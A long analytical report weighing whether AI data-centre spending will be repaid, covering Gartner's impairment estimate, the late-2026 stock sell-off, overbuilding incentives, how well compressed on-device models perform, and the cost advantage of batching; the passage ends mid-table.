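The hardest objection to answer is that many business tasks benefit little from a more capable model beyond a certain point. Once a model reads the total on every invoice correctly, a better model can't improve the result, and lowering the cost of reading invoices won't increase the number a company receives. The same is true of much of the sorting, checking and form-filling in an office.

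Jevons allowed for such cases. He excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his argument, and accepted that most of the coal families saved would stay in the ground. Food is another example, and NPR cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who notes that American farming employed 40% of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Farmers became far more productive, but people could eat only so much more.

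The second camp can answer that customers will spend the savings on something else. Jevons thought that coal saved in industry was "only saved from one use to be employed in others". The outcome for data centres depends on how much of today's computing goes to tasks for which demand is limited, and on how quickly other uses grow.

Suppose that half of data centres' computing goes to tasks with a ceiling, that the number of these tasks is fixed, and that demand for the other half has an elasticity of 1.3. After a 13-fold gain in efficiency, the first half would need only 0.04 times the original total, while the second would grow to 1.08 times that total. Data centres would do 1.12 times their original work if they kept everything, and 1.08 times if every task with a ceiling moved to phones. Moving those tasks would make little difference to data centres because the efficiency gain would already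 have removed nearly all the computing they need.

If the elasticity of the second half is 0.8 instead, it shrinks to 0.30. Data centres would then have about a third of their original work, even if no task moved to a device.

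## The case that too much is being built, whatever devices can do

The third camp expects data centres to lose money even if no work moves to phones. In its view, companies are building more than customers will pay for, and competition keeps prices too low to cover their costs. On-device models could make both problems worse.

### Gartner's calculation

The camp's main estimate comes from the research firm Gartner. In October, Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if companies keep spending at their current pace. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, gives most of the steps:

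1. AI providers spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030. Counting 2025 as well brings the total to $7.5 trillion, according to Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*.
2. Data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover that spending, pay their financing costs and earn 12% on the capital they have invested. Gartner treats 12% as the lowest return investors will accept.
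3. At most $3.6 trillion of what businesses and consumers pay for AI will be attributable to the data centres.
4. The gap is therefore 8.5 − 3.6 = $4.9 trillion.
5. More than $3.5 trillion of spending is exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion of asset value through 2032. Owners don't earn their 12% until the end of 2032 at the earliest.

The gap is larger than the exposed sum because part of the missing revenue would have been profit and interest. An owner can't write down profit it never earned, only the value that its data centres and chips still have in the accounts. That value falls each year through depreciation.

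As a rough example, suppose spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $2 trillion in 2030, to match Gartner's total of $7.5 trillion, and owners spread every cost evenly over six years. By the end of 2030 they would have deducted about $3 trillion. The remaining $4.5 trillion on their books would be the most they could write down, however little revenue came in. An impairment of $3.5 trillion would remove more than three-quarters of that value.

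Even without the 12% return, with investors earning nothing and lenders charging no interest, $3.6 trillion of revenue would fall $3.4 trillion short of the capital spending, or $3.9 trillion short if 2025 is included.

The cut-off date matters much more. Gartner's $8.5 trillion is larger than all the capital spending, so it seems to include the full price of servers companies buy in 2030 and run for years afterwards. In the example above, only $3 trillion of the cost belongs to the years up to 2030, and a 12% annual return on the money still tied up adds about $1.5 trillion. Owners would then need about $4.5 trillion plus running costs, and the shortfall would be closer to $1 trillion than to $5 trillion. They would still have to earn the rest after 2030, from chips that newer ones may have overtaken.

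Gartner also has to decide how much AI revenue to attribute to data centres. It expects less than half to go to companies that own much infrastructure, because most AI companies rent theirs. If a customer pays a company that rents $100 and the company spends $60 of it on computing, the data-centre owner receives only the $60. Hong reports different figures, with total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion and no more than 30% of it, or about $1.3 trillion, set against the investment. The two estimates must therefore cover different revenue or different years. Either might miss some of what AI earns inside other businesses, such as the extra advertising Meta sells when its models choose better adverts.

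Gartner's explanation does not include on-device models. If they took a fifth of the $3.6 trillion, the gap would grow from $4.9 trillion to $5.6 trillion, and devices would account for about 13% of the larger gap.

### What customers are paying

Gartner (2025) warned that the supply of AI agents far exceeded demand and that a market correction would follow. That warning was about companies selling agent software, and it is a poor guide to demand for computing, which grew strongly over the following year. In May, Gartner (2026) said companies had little appetite for disruptive change and preferred small projects that make existing work a bit more efficient, though it expected 2026 to be the turning point.

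OpenAI's recent results are more worrying for data-centre owners. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders blame the disappointing launch of the GPT-6.2 models and say customers have not increased their spending. OpenAI replies that its advertising business is growing rapidly and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity.

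OpenAI's annualised revenue is a projection that adds income from current subscriptions to a forecast of a year's usage based on recent data, so two flat months may mean little. Even so, Gartner's $8.5 trillion, spread evenly from 2026 to 2030, is $1.7 trillion a year, and OpenAI's entire annualised revenue would cover only 3% of that.

Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI's customers have switched to running models on their own laptops. Some may have switched to Anthropic, which Landymore says dominates sales to businesses, and Anthropic's models also run in data centres.

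Other customers are trying to spend less on AI altogether. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, describe companies replacing expensive frontier models with open-weight ones and using software to route each task to a suitable model. Goldman Sachs has barred staff who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the expense. MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses. They also cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024.

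They share the first camp's belief in "good enough", but the work they describe can stay in the data centre. If a company switches to a model that needs a tenth as much computing, the data centre's owner loses nine-tenths of that work unless the company makes more requests. Moving the requests to a phone afterwards would take away only the remaining tenth.

### Margins like an airline's

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI boom, thinks competition will keep profits low even if people use a great deal of AI (reported in Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). He writes that AI companies are all building more or less the same product, so they compete on price while paying for ever larger data centres to train and run new models. He expects them to resemble airlines, with "small margins,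 intense competition, high expenses" and a dependence on equipment that other firms make.

Running a data centre's chips costs little compared with buying them, so an owner with idle chips is in a similar position to an airline with empty seats. An empty seat earns nothing, so the airline will sell it for anything above the small cost of carrying one more passenger. If its rivals do the same, fares may not cover the cost of the aircraft.

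On-device models could push prices down without taking much work away from data centres. A provider can't charge much for correcting a letter if the customer's laptop can do it for free, even if the customer never sets it up to do so. Cheap open-weight models in the cloud also push prices down, and Marcus stresses these, pointing to American companies' growing use of Chinese models.

His argument fits companies that sell models better than companies that own chips. Tunguz found that GPU rents have been rising, so there is no sign of a price war among chip owners yet. But chip owners depend on AI companies for much of that rent. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore, and it can keep renting as much as it does only while investors are willing to fund it.

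Customers also don't treat the models as interchangeable. If they did, a disappointing GPT-6.2 would hardly have affected OpenAI's sales. Marcus also complains that the spending has failed to fix the models' errors, but the argument about margins doesn't depend on that. Companies can improve their models enormously and still make little money if they all improve at the same pace.

### The November sell-off

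Investors had begun to worry about revenue before November. AI shares fell on 8 October after news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). On 29 October Alphabet lost 13% of its value, or $500 billion, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Cracks start to widen in AI boom* (2026).

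The biggest fall came on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell 5.5%. Nvidia lost 9.3%, its rival AMD 17.3% and CoreWeave 9.8%. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, put the day's losses at roughly $3 trillion. Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell another 10% in a week, its worst since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). By 1 December it had risen to about 2% above its 5 November close, according to figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but technology shares fell sharply again on 4 December.

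Reporters and analysts disagree about the cause:

- **The election.** Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships, including that of Texas, and voters backed local measures against data centres. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that construction would slow.
- **Borrowing costs.** The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, and companies need to borrow heavily to build data centres.
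- **Overinvestment.** MacCarthy and Klaus blame a growing recognition that revenue would not match the spending. They point out that AI shares were falling well before the vote, and that CoreWeave lost 17% the week after Gartner published its estimate.
- **Trouble among the companies themselves.** NPR adds the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the way Nvidia invests in and lends to companies that buy its chips.

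The first and third explanations imply opposite things about capacity, because investors who feared the election expected companies to build too few data centres and those who feared overinvestment expected them to build too many. Trading on 4 November looks more like a response to the election. Vertiv, which supplies equipment for data centres, fell 13% while some of the biggest companies paying for them rose, as one would expect if investors thought suppliers would lose orders and their customers would save money. The slide in October fits MacCarthy and Klaus's account better. Borrowing costs may have contributed to the longer decline but can't explain trading on 5 November, when the yield on ten-year government bonds fell.

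AP and NPR do not list on-device models among the causes of the fall in share prices. Such a fall reflects what investors fear about future profits, so it isn't evidence that data centres are short of work.

### Why companies might build too much

Will Sommer, one of the analysts behind Gartner's estimate, blames rivalry. "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026). A full-stack company would sell everything from computing to finished applications.

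Suppose five companies correctly predict that customers will need 100 data centres for AI in 2030. Each builds 30 because it intends to win 30% of the market. Together they build 150, which is 50 too many, because five companies can't each win 30%.

They may keep building even when they can foresee this. MacCarthy and Klaus compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by competing but both would do better if neither did. Below is an invented example of how one company's profit might depend on what its rival does.

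| | Rival builds modestly | Rival builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds modestly | Gains $10 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| Company builds heavily | Gains $14 billion | Loses $2 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off building heavily. The rival reasons the same way, so both build heavily and each loses $2 billion, when both could have gained $10 billion. A more accurate forecast of demand wouldn't help, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to hold back.

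The dilemma disappears if falling behind costs less than overbuilding. MacCarthy and Klaus call the race foolish because they doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic can gain a lasting lead, but OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests that even a temporary setback is expensive.

Companies also differ in how much overbuilding they can survive. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have other businesses that can cover their losses. Neoclouds, which rent out AI computing, lack that cushion, and many have borrowed heavily. Gartner expects spending on the kind of computing they offer to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. That would be less than a tenth of the nearly $2 trillion it expects companies to invest in AI in 2030. It predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by then. Their data centres could keep running under new owners, who might buy them cheaply enough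 to make a profit.

### The builders' replies

The companies building data centres can point to signed contracts. Software Strategies Blog cites a Citi estimate that the hyperscalers' order backlogs totalled roughly $1.7 trillion by the middle of 2026, two and a half times as much as a year before. Oracle alone reported $664 billion of orders it had yet to deliver. Signed contracts are much better evidence than a forecast, but $1.7 trillion is only a fifth of Gartner's $8.5 trillion, and a contract is worth only what the customer can pay. The bills that Rosenthal expects AI companies to face in 2027 and 2028 are several times their current revenue.

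Microsoft and Amazon, which are both building data centres, have also told investors this year that they are short of capacity. There could still be a glut in 2029, because data centres take years to build. The shortage also depends on the price of AI. OpenAI loses money on its operations, so some of today's demand is for AI sold below cost, and customers might want less if they had to pay the full cost.

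Their boldest reply is that building too little is riskier than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made this case to analysts in July 2024, noting that Alphabet could find other uses for surplus equipment. This may well be true for one company, as it is in the table above. But if every company acts on it, the industry ends up with the surplus that Gartner fears.

### Limits on construction

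Opponents of data centres may prevent some of that surplus. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. They cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states backing a pause, and another that half of proposed additions nationwide are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. The investor and analyst Paul Kedrosky thinks the backlash against the companies "might save them from themselves". For example, if the industry could support only 100 new data centres but planned 1,000, a pause could stop companies building many of the other 900.

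Electricity also limits what companies can build, although they are finding ways to get power without relying on the grid. Xinhua mentions reports that SpaceX plans to power a data centre in Texas with fuel cells.

A pause would protect the owners of existing data centres, since their customers would have fewer alternatives. It would help less if a company had already ordered chips for data centres that aren't built yet, because chips in a warehouse earn nothing while newer ones come out. Scarce capacity would also keep cloud computing expensive, giving developers another reason to move whatever work they can to phones and laptops.

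## How much AI work phones and laptops can do

A phone or laptop can take on AI work only if it can hold a model that does the work well enough. Memory is the main obstacle, though developers have found ways around much of it. The best models that fit on a good laptop now answer most short questions well, but they still do badly at long tasks, long documents and factual recall. People who own a device with a capable model also don't necessarily use it.

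### Why memory is the limit

A chip reads a model's parameters from memory for every token, so the model has to fit in memory and the chip has to read it quickly enough that the user doesn't give up waiting.

Fitting is hard on a phone. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.6 27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters. Each normally takes 16 bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so the model needs:

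27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB

A model on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use only about 6 GB. That space must hold both the model and its key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that grows with every token the model reads or writes.

Speed is the other constraint. The iPhone 16 Pro's chip reads 60 GB of memory a second, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues. If it reads the whole model once for each token, it could generate at most 15 tokens a second, or about 11 words, with a 4 GB model. The desktop Mac in their study reads its memory nine times as fast.

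### Making models smaller

The most direct remedy is quantisation, using fewer bits for each parameter. A good 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B takes about 18 GB, which is more than 4 bits per parameter would need, because such versions usually keep some parameters at higher precision. In July 2026 the company PrismML released two much smaller versions under the name Bonsai 27B. In the smaller one, every parameter is either −1 or +1, which takes a single bit. Each group of parameters also shares a 16-bit number that sets its scale, which adds an eighth of a bit per parameter. At 1.125 bits each, 27 billion parameters take 3.8 GB, close to the 3.9 GB PrismML gives for the whole model. The larger version also allows parameters to be 0.

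| Version | Bits per parameter | Size | Average of 15 tests | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 | 54 GB | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Bonsai 27B, for laptops | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.5 | 74.0 |
| Bonsai 27B, for phones | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 | 66.0 |

By these figures, which are PrismML's own, the phone version keeps 90% of the original's average score at a fourteenth of the size. It loses little in maths but much more in operating other software (tool use), which agents depend on. Its tool-use score drops by 14 points, with failures rising from 20 in 100 to 34, although PrismML writes that tool use stays "within a few points" of the original.

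PrismML has shown the model running on an iPhone, but the company had loaded the image beforehand, so the demonstration didn't show part of the wait. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, which compares models for phones, lists PrismML among the companies whose models it has scored, but its iPhone speed chart doesn't include PrismML. The chart leaves out models that didn't fit on the phone or took too long.

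Milder compression reduces accuracy less. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points when they compressed models from 16 bits to 8, and by about as much again from 8 to 4. They advise developers to choose a larger model and compress it heavily, but their own example doesn't clearly support this. On a graduate-level exam, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 49.0%, while a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which takes up about the same memory, scored 48.5%. That difference is too small to mean much.

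Distillation, or training on a larger model's answers, improves a small model without making it larger. DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using answers from its R1 model, which is about 20 times as large. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's own version of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. The distilled model needs no more memory, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a phone produces those extra tokens slowly.

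Sparse models address the speed problem. Developers divide most of the model into parts called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The chip reads less data per token, so the model generates text faster, but all the experts must normally stay in memory. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) compared two models from the company Liquid AI on an iPhone 17 Pro. The sparse one has about 8 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them, called active parameters, for each token. It finished a standard request in 5.7 seconds. The other uses all of its 2.6 billion parameters for each token and took 8.0 seconds.

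### Apple's model in flash storage

Apple can run a sparse model without keeping all of it in memory. Its most capable on-device model, which it developed with Google and announced in June 2026, has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. The whole model is stored in flash, where a device also keeps photos and apps. Flash is much slower than memory, so the device can't fetch new experts for each token. Instead, Apple says, a small part of the model selects a set of experts based on the request and updates the selection from time to time while generating the answer. Other experts are always active, so the device has less to copy from flash.

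In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) tested Apple's model on a MacBook Pro. Its 20 billion parameters take up 4.95 GB of storage, or about 2 bits each. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety filters occupied about 2 GB of memory, while an open-weight model of similar size occupied about 15 GB. On 20 maths problems, Apple's model used roughly a third as much energy as the open model that used the least, but it scored lowest of the four models he tested.

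That result fits Apple's advice to app developers. According to Simon, Apple recommends its on-device model for summarising, classifying and rewriting text, picking out names and dates, and writing dialogue for games. Apple tells developers to avoid using it for basic maths, code and logical reasoning.

Apple sends its most demanding AI work, including agents and complex reasoning, to a model that runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple makes most of its money from devices and so has a strong reason to keep work on them, which makes this choice good evidence that its phones can't yet do that work. Its server models have also improved faster than its basic on-device model. In Apple's own comparisons, graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter on-device model on 45.6% of prompts and the previous year's version on 23.3%. For the main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%.

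### A million questions

Most claims that small models can do much of a data centre's work rest on *Intelligence per Watt*, the Stanford and Together AI study that Klement used. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave over 20 small models about a million questions. Half were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, and almost all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as maths and physics. The remaining 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams. The study counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters.

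The researchers marked the exams and reasoning problems against known answers. For the chat prompts, they had another AI model compare each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted the reply as a success if it won or tied.

The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the questions and the best of 2024 on 48.7%. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached 71.3%. When the researchers used whichever local model did best on each question, the figure rose to 88.7%.

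Besides relying on hindsight, that last number rises with the number of models, whether or not any of them is good. One of the exams offers ten possible answers to each question. If 20 models guessed independently and at random, the chance that at least one was right would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The figure is close to 88.7% only by coincidence, because the models in the study do much better than guessing and often make the same mistakes. For a user with one model on a laptop, the relevant figure is 71.3%.

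Picking models this way also made the local ones appear to beat the cloud. On the reasoning problems and both exams, the local models together outscored the leading cloud models, with 88.3% against 82.9% on reasoning, for example. The researchers attribute this to choosing from over 20 local models but only three cloud ones. However, the cloud figures are identical to the scores of the best single cloud model on each test, so only the local side seems to have benefited from hindsight.

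According to an appendix to the study, at least one local model solved 98.4% of the chat prompts but only 63.0% of the reasoning problems, far below the 88.3% in the main text. The researchers use the average of the appendix's chat and reasoning figures, 80.7%, when they simulate dividing work between devices and the cloud. The 63.0% is hard to explain, because GPT-OSS-120B alone solved about 65%. Perhaps the appendix covers fewer models.

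The chat results are weak evidence of how close smaller models are to the frontier. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89.2% of prompts when judged against Qwen3-235B, while GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, succeeded on 81.9%. Few people who had used both would have called GPT-OSS-120B better. Probably either the prompts were too easy to separate good models from very good ones, or the judge preferred a certain style. Almost half of the prompts concerned arts, entertainment and media, where taste matters more than accuracy.

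### Which devices can run these models

GPT-OSS-120B runs locally only on an expensive computer. It has few active parameters but about 120 billion in total, and the researchers ran it on a desktop Mac with 128 GB of memory. The table below shows smaller models' average scores across the four sets of questions, with one cloud model for comparison. Scores differ by up to a point between the study's tables. The memory figures cover only the parameters, at 4 bits each.

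| Model | Memory needed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | About 11 GB | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cloud only | 80.3% |

The cloud model also failed a fifth of the questions. If a local model scores 72%, sending the other 28% of questions to a data centre would only partly help, because every model failed many of them. On these tests, the large desktop scored about eight points below the best cloud model of October 2025, and a good laptop about 14 points below.

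Some of the progress since 2023 came from using hardware with more memory than the 24 GB graphics card that ran that year's best local model. But GPT-OSS-20B needs only about half that memory and scored 66.7%, nearly three times the 2023 model's score, so most of the improvement would have happened without larger machines.

Phones did much worse. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB of memory, with a smaller set of questions. At 4-bit precision, it got 38.0% right and took 37 seconds per question. The same model on the desktop Mac got 44.5% right in 3.5 seconds per question.

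These results are all for single questions with single answers. The researchers also tested models as agents, which use tools to complete longer tasks. On 80 command-line tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 28.2% of the time on the Mac and 30.4% on a server with eight H100s. On 165 general research tasks, the better of the two models they ran on the Mac scored 14.2%, against 16.4% on the server.

The researchers take the small gap as a sign that their main findings also apply to agents. But they ran the same open-weight models in both places, so the test shows only that a model loses little quality when it is moved to a Mac. It doesn't compare those models with the frontier models that people rent for such work. The Mac also took about 11 times as long.

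### How far devices trail the frontier

Newer tests make it possible to compare phones, graphics cards and the largest open-weight models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis tested 41 compressed models for phones. Each had to fit in 8 GB of memory along with a short conversation, and 33 of them ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The company averaged the models' results on five tests, covering tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and maths. Two models with about 3 billion parameters each shared the top score of 63 out of 100. Liquid AI made one of them and also measured the models' speed, though Artificial Analysis checked its method.

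A 9-billion-parameter Alibaba model scored 79% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models in the world in December 2024, scored 75% in Epoch AI's data. However, many small models do well only by writing long answers. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to the number of tokens the iPhone could generate in a minute, the best score fell from 63 to 47. One of the two winners dropped to 18 because, at 14 tokens a second, it ran out of time while still reasoning.

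A gaming graphics card is much more capable. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that run on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

Epoch AI's later scores allow a rough update. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

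| Model | Released | Where it can run | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Cloud only | 147.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | Computer with 128 GB | 140.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | Gaming graphics card | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Large server | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Cloud only | 159.4 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, which at 4 bits take about 18 GB and fit easily into the RTX 5090's 32 GB. It scored slightly below o3, which was ten months older, so the lag was near the long end of the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI tested the full version on a server, and compressing it to 4 bits would probably lower its score a little. The score is also uncertain by several points either way. Models that fit on a graphics card are keeping pace with the frontier but show no sign here of catching up.

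Even people who promote local AI don't expect the gap to close soon. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on an RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, in about 18 months.

The AI models that high-memory laptops can run have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most that Apple offered throughout the period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis rose from 10 to 47. That is a large rise, and it required no new hardware. But the article overstates it by calling it a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, because a model that scores 40 on such an index isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

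Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models of any size lag the frontier by four months, up from three months in October 2025, but these models are far too big for personal devices. Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of the Kimi model in the table, takes up about 250 GB even at 3 bits per parameter, according to *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026). Leitch ran it on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, a custom order that Apple no longer lists.

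### Where devices still fail

Long tasks are the clearest weakness of on-device models. Artificial Analysis left its usual agent tests out of the phone comparison because small models "rarely finish at all" and nearly all score close to zero. Larger local models can complete some of these tasks, as the results from the 128 GB Mac show, but they fail more than half the time.

Many long jobs also require a model to revise earlier work without damaging it. Leitch tested this by asking models to add to a diagram of causes and effects without changing the existing links. Seven of the eight cloud models succeeded in at least five of eight attempts. Kimi K2.5 succeeded once and a 397-billion-parameter Alibaba model never did, although both were nearly as good as the cloud models at drawing a new diagram from a text. One other local model succeeded six times, so size alone doesn't explain the failures.

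Long documents can also exceed the memory limit, because the key-value cache grows with the text. Leitch asked models to find errors in other people's simulation models, using prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens, about as long as a novel. The best local models passed between none and half of these tests. One version of Kimi K2.5 ran out of the memory available to its graphics processor at about 60,000 tokens, even on the 512 GB machine. Phones reach their limit much sooner. Artificial Analysis caps its main results at 16,000 tokens, partly because a cache for 64,000 doesn't fit in a phone's memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues excluded prompts longer than 32,000 characters, or about 5,000 words, so they didn't test for this weakness.

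Small models also store fewer facts because they have fewer parameters. In the phone tests, the best model answered only 15% of Artificial Analysis' factual questions correctly. Some of the models declined to answer when they lacked the information, but one version of Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter model almost always made up an answer.

This weakness matters more than the Stanford study suggests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that 77% of ChatGPT queries are requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, which they consider well suited to local models. That is plausible for writing, but requests for information need a model that has learned the facts or can look them up. A phone can search the web, and the best small models choose and use tools correctly about three-quarters of the time in the phone tests, but the pages a search returns also take up memory.

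Heavy use also drains the battery. In the iPhone 16 Pro test, the phone drew 9.5 watts for 36.8 seconds per question, or about 0.1 watt-hours. An iPhone battery holds roughly 14 watt-hours, so about 140 such questions would empty it. That is enough for someone who asks a few questions a day but not for an agent that works all afternoon. Artificial Analysis calculates that writing 64,000 tokens on an iPhone 17 Pro would take about 20 minutes. At the same 9.5 watts, that would use nearly a quarter of the battery.

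A phone also has no fan, and it slows its chip when it gets too hot. Liquid AI measured speeds in a climate-controlled room to keep the results consistent. The same model may run more slowly in a warm car.

### Who uses on-device models

Apple has brought on-device models to more people than anyone who asks users to download one. The latest version of its Mac operating system includes a model on every Mac that supports Apple's AI features, and Simon notes that any program can call it with a single command. He also found that Apple's software lists 135 uses for the model. The number of installed models is a poor guide to how much work they do, though, and Apple's announcement does not include the number of requests that stay on the device.

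Most of the uses Apple describes are small. Its larger on-device model produces Siri's new voices and turns speech into text, and graders preferred its dictation to that of Apple's previous system by 44.7% to 17.6%. These features improve on Apple's earlier speech software, so they probably take very little work away from the chatbots and agents that companies are building data centres for. Summaries and rewriting are more direct substitutes, because many people use ChatGPT for those tasks.

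Some developers go further and run open-weight models themselves. Saad-Falcon and colleagues name nine open-source projects for running personal agents on people's own devices and take them as a sign of growing interest, but don't say how many people use them. The list also includes programs that can't contain a language model. One runs in under 10 MB of memory, whereas the smallest models in the phone tests need about 400 MB. An agent like this may run on its owner's device, but the model it calls has to run somewhere else, quite possibly in a data centre.

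## Whether a token costs less on a device or in a data centre

Someone who already owns a capable laptop can run a small model on it for less than the cloud charges, because the only new expense is electricity. But the cloud is much cheaper for someone who would have to buy the laptop first. Most of data centres' cost advantage comes from batching, which lets one chip serve dozens of people at once.

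### How batching works

A chip reads a model's active parameters from memory for every token it generates. Its top speed for a single user, in tokens per second, is therefore its memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read each second) divided by the size of those parameters.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token. At 4 bits each, they take up 4 GB. The fastest version of Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB a second, so its limit is:

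546 ÷ 4 ≈ 136 tokens a second

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, reads 4,800 GB a second from memory and could generate 1,200 tokens a second for one user. That is about nine times as fast, but the H200 is also far more expensive, so speed alone wouldn't make its tokens cheap.

Sharing makes them cheap. Fetching a parameter from memory takes much longer than doing the arithmetic with it, so a chip with one user spends most of its time waiting. If 64 people want answers, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. It then writes 64 tokens, one for each person, in about the time it would have needed for one:

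1,200 × 64 = 76,800 tokens a second

That is over 560 times the M4 Max's limit. A laptop could also batch its work if its owner had 64 documents to summarise, but a single conversation has only one response to generate at a time.

A real H200 would produce far fewer than 76,800 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so that speed would need about 1.2 quadrillion operations a second, slightly more than the chip can manage at 16-bit precision. The estimate also leaves out the key-value cache, which slows the chip more because each conversation needs its own. For a model of this size, a 4,000-token conversation adds about half a gigabyte. With 64 such conversations, the H200 has to read 36 GB for each round of tokens instead of 4 GB, and its limit drops to about 8,500 tokens a second. The M4 Max, with one conversation, drops only to 121. The H200's lead shrinks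 from 560-fold to 70-fold, and longer conversations shrink it further.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to process the user's prompt and to unpack compressed parameters, which can cancel out the benefit of a smaller model. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) tested small models on two phones and a server, and found that 4-bit versions used less energy per token than 2-bit ones, even though the chip had to read more data.

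Measurements show that batching works, though less well than the simple formula suggests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's newer B200 chip. Each question took 6,449 joules (a joule is one watt for one second) when the chip handled one request at a time, and 548 joules when it handled 64. The chip's power draw rose from 255 watts to 883. If those power figures apply to the same model, the B200 answered one question in about 25 seconds, or 64 questions in about 40. Each person waited over 50% longer, but the chip answered about 41 times as many questions in the same time.

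### What the user pays

Suppose a laptop draws 40 watts and generates 100 tokens a second. A million tokens take 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, and use 0.11 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 1.7 cents.

The laptop costs far more than the electricity. If someone buys a $2,500 laptop to run AI and uses it to generate text for an hour a day for three years, it produces 394 million tokens at $6.34 per million, before electricity. Few people need that much text, since an hour's output is about 270,000 words. Vinjam and Narukulla assume 30 requests a day, which at 500 tokens per answer would take the laptop two and a half minutes.

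For comparison, Saad-Falcon and colleagues list August 2025 prices from the marketplace OpenRouter. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of the size used in this example, cost 3.5 cents per million input tokens and 13.8 cents per million output tokens.

| How the user gets the tokens | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|
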